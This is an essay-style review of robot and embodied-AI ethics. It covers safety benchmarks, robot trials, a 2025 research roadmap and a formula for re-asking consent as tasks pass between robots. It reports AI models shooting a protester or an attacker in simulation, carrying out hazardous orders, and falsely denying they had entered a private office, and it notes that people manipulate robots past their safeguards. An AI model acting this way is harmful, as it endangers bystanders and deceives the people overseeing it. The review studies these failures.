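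In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that the company's new planning model followed safety instructions and detected people better than earlier ones, and that it stopped a humanoid when somebody came near. However, Google DeepMind warns that this stopping ability is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need an ordinary protective stop that works regardless of the model's output. People can also manipulate some of these robots into ignoring their safeguards, and Google's newest benchmark, from November 2026, measures how well a model resists such manipulation.

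Google DeepMind writes these tests and also builds models that are evaluated with them. This is understandable, since few others had worked on the problem, but a buyer would have more reason to trust a test that the manufacturer did not design.

### Giving the models a body

Other groups ran their own experiments in the autumn of 2026. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test that a group called Robocurve published in September. The researchers repeatedly ordered three AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, to perform five hazardous tasks with real two-armed robots. In 300 trials, the systems explicitly refused on safety grounds 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided equally among the models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations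 of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

Leong (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that the systems went ahead with dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time. Stabbing a doll injures nobody, so a system that recognised the doll might have had no reason to refuse. Researchers cannot repeat the trial with a child to find out. But that explanation could reassure a household only if the robot never mistook a sleeping child for a doll.

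RoboHarm tested whether models obey bad orders. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what a model does when its order is harmless and something unexpected happens. They put each of five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun, and told it only to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anybody.

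The two shootings are morally different. Many people think it is permissible to use force to stop a violent attack, though a robot with other tools might have stopped this one without killing. Hardly anyone thinks a late package justifies shooting a protester. An engineer could prevent both shootings by not giving a delivery robot a gun, which is the solution van Wynsberghe and Robbins would favor. That solution works less well for a kitchen robot, which needs a knife to cook.

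Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, presenting each situation both as a written question and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. In their written answers, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 runs that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

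Bhamidipaty and colleagues chose situations likely to expose failures, so their results do not imply that three in ten household robots would give a toddler a knife. They attribute much of the failure to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. Even a model that would refuse to give a toddler a knife may hand one over if it fails to detect that the person asking is a toddler. Better vision might fix that, but it would not fix the false denials, because in those cases the model had at least some indication of the truth.

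The comparison matters to anyone who approves such robots, because a buyer could learn little about a robot from a company's excellent results on written tests, even if the tests were accurate.

### The 2025 roadmap and the earlier lists

Few of these results existed when researchers met in September 2023 to draw up a new agenda for the field. The roadmap that Araiza-Illan and colleagues published in 2025 lists 28 gaps in three tables, with the twelve more urgent ones in the first. Four of these should see progress in the short term, including better teaching and practical measures of whether people can understand and predict a robot. Seven more have a medium-term outlook, among them agreed training data, a way to report irresponsible incidents, and a market for second-hand robots. Progress on the twelfth, conflicts between values, should take longer.

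The second table lists eight slightly less urgent gaps, such as cheaper insurance for responsibly made robots and norms for how robots should act in the world. The third lists eight questions that deserve more attention but that the roadmap assigns to nobody. One is whether society gains or loses as dealing with robots becomes more like dealing with people.

The table below compares the roadmap with Veruggio's of 2006 and Sullins's ten questions of 2011.

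| Problem | 2006 | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | Unclear liability for several types of robot | Who is to blame, and whether people use robots to escape blame | Cheaper insurance, and how a robot's agency relates to responsibility |
| Attachment | Lonely users, children, sexual robots | Friendship, sex robots, care of children and old people | Children who treat robots as best friends |
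| Privacy | Loss of privacy at home | Records of family life | A core value, for bystanders as well as owners |
| The robot's own moral choices | Left out | How a robot recognises a moral situation | Planning when values conflict, and moral agency |
| Environment | Over-exploitation by outdoor robots | Waste, and robots that monitor nature | Materials, energy, repair and disposal of all robots |
| Jobs | Job losses | Not listed | Mentioned under fairness, but not among the gaps |
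| Weapons | One of eight types of robot | The most important subject | Mentioned under dignity, but not among the gaps |
| Incident reporting | Not listed | Not listed | One of the more urgent gaps |
| General-purpose AI | Not listed | Not listed | Discussed under safety, but not among the gaps |

Responsibility, attachment and privacy appear in all three lists. They are also the problems that depend least on how a robot works. A family can become attached to a robot, or be unable to get compensation for an injury, whether the robot runs on a script or a language model.

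Incident reporting is a new concern. In 2006 the contributors asked for black-box recorders in humanoids, but there was little to report because hardly any robots were in public places. Both earlier lists touched on the environment. In 2006 the worry was about what robots might do to the planet, while Araiza-Illan and colleagues also ask where the materials come from, whether the energy used by machine learning is justified, and what happens to broken robots. They compare abandoned robots to the dead satellites that litter low orbits, and suggest that a robot with a short life could be made of cardboard.

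Their proposals can conflict. A second-hand market would keep robots in use longer, but a used household robot may hold a map of its last owner's home and may no longer receive software updates. The buyer would also need to know who is liable if outdated software causes an injury.

Weapons lost the most prominence, even though governments were still arguing about a treaty in November 2026. A likely explanation is that diplomats, lawyers and campaigners had taken over the problem, and that a seminar mostly of roboticists and philosophers interested in civilian robots left it to them. Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that most of them work in rich Western countries and that they did not cover the law.

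The 2025 roadmap is weakest on general-purpose AI. Its discussion of safety describes language models that people can adapt to many tasks, but only one of its 28 gaps, on training data, comes close to addressing them. No gap concerns a robot whose maker cannot list all its tasks, or a model that behaves well when producing text but badly when controlling a robot. The seminar's date explains this better than oversight does, since vision-language-action models were only just appearing at the time.

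### Consent when robots pass tasks to one another

Another recent problem is missing from all three lists. Google's planning models can now coordinate several robots, so the robot someone speaks to may not be the one that does the work. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that a person's consent can lose its meaning as robots pass a task along. In one example, a resident tells a home robot to keep the house tidy. It assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third throw out expired food. Each robot interprets its order reasonably, but the resident never agreed to have anything thrown away.

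Haklidir compares this to a responsibility gap, except that permission is missing rather than someone to blame. The problem gets worse with time, because a patient who agreed to something in the morning may have changed her mind by the afternoon. It also gets worse further along the chain, because the last robot may not know what conditions she attached.

Haklidir proposes a score that tells robots when to ask again:

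Γ = α × I + β × T + γ × D + λ × A

Each term runs from 0 to 1. I is how irreversible the action is. T is the time since the person agreed, divided by the longest time that consent should last. D is the length of the chain, divided by the longest length allowed. A is how vague the original permission was. The weights add up to 1.

In the worked example, a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The robot nurse passes the delivery of a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes the job of giving it to a bedside robot. The medicine scores 0.6 for irreversibility. Three hours have gone by out of a maximum of eight, the chain has a length of three out of a maximum of five, and the vagueness is 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the others,

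Γ = 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the bedside robot has to ask the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking.

The answer depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the hospital let consent last 24 hours instead of eight, the medicine's score would fall to 0.445, and the score would not require the robot to ask. The score of 0.6 is also debatable. Haklidir observes that nobody can take back a medicine once a robot has given it, and in the same framework any action that scores 0.7 or more always requires fresh consent. Haklidir presents the formula as a way to structure a risk assessment and says the weights and threshold still need testing.

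The framework also includes a simpler check that compares each action with a list of what the person agreed to. "Daily care" did not include giving medicines, so this check would flag the problem without any arithmetic. A simple rule also works for the resident with the untidy kitchen. Because throwing things away is irreversible, the robot first stops and shows her what it plans to discard.

Human staff hand tasks to one another, and patients do not consent again to each new nurse. Patients rely on shared rules about what nurses do, and on the next nurse noticing if they look ill or object. Hospitals could write similar rules for robots, which would reduce the need to ask for consent repeatedly. This works less well in another of Haklidir's examples, in which a factory worker agrees to work beside one robot and then finds that a second has rearranged the workspace on the first one's instructions.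 Neither robot has an established role from which she could know what to expect.

Haklidir checked four European laws and found that none covers consent that passes between robots. The data protection rules require consent to be specific and let people withdraw it, but they concern personal data, not what a machine does to someone's body or belongings. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the dangers of robots that work alongside people, but it does not require the robots to check that those people have agreed to what the robots do.

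### Is robot ethics still a field of its own?

If the same model can answer letters and control a robot, it is reasonable to ask whether robots still need an ethics of their own. One view is that the difficult ethical problems now lie in the model and belong to AI ethics and AI safety, the fields that study how to make AI systems fair, honest and controllable. The stereotypes in Hundt's experiment came from a model trained on internet data, and the companies that train such models are best placed to remove them.

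Some researchers already treat a robot's body as a minor detail. In Meta's paper *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) group robots with smart glasses and on-screen animated characters. They single out two ethical issues, neither of which requires a machine that can move: privacy and security, and people's tendency to treat machines as human. Perlo and colleagues think robots deserve special attention, but concede that many of the risks are extensions of those from other AI and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term.

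Araiza-Illan and colleagues defend the other view, that responsible robotics involves more than applying responsible AI to robots. A robot can hit someone, and it has to react in real time with whatever computing power it can carry. Privacy also differs, because a person who is undressing may feel watched by a robot in the room even if it stores nothing. Deleting data afterwards does not undo that intrusion.

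Refusing an order is also riskier for a robot than for a chatbot. An unsure chatbot can decline to answer, usually leaving the user no worse off, but a robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed cannot safely refuse to continue. A rule that the robot must stop when somebody comes near may also be wrong if that person is a nurse rushing to help. A safety method that relies on refusal must therefore also specify how to stop, which depends on the robot's body and what it is holding.

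The comparison by Bhamidipaty and colleagues supports both sides to some extent. The failures were in the model, and the remedy may be more of the kind of training that improved its written answers. But nobody would have found the failures without putting the model in a robot, at least a simulated one. If future models behaved the same way in robots as in writing, AI safety researchers could do most of this work with written tests. As long as they don't, people who know about robots have to design the rooms, tasks and bodies to test them in.

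If the fields merged, it would also be unclear who should do some of the work. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. That emphasis is expected in a review of safety engineering, so it does not show that nobody studies the ethics of humanoids. But it does suggest that engineers are unlikely to take up those questions if robot ethicists stop asking them.

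The order for a toasty bath shows how AI companies and engineers might divide the work. The company can train the model to ask how hot the water should be, and the engineer can fit a valve that keeps it from scalding anyone. Neither measure settles whether an old man may have his bath hotter than his nurse thinks wise. The Sharkeys were already asking in 2012 how much control an old person should have over a robot. A better model makes the robot more likely to be able to do what he asks, but it doesn't answer that question.
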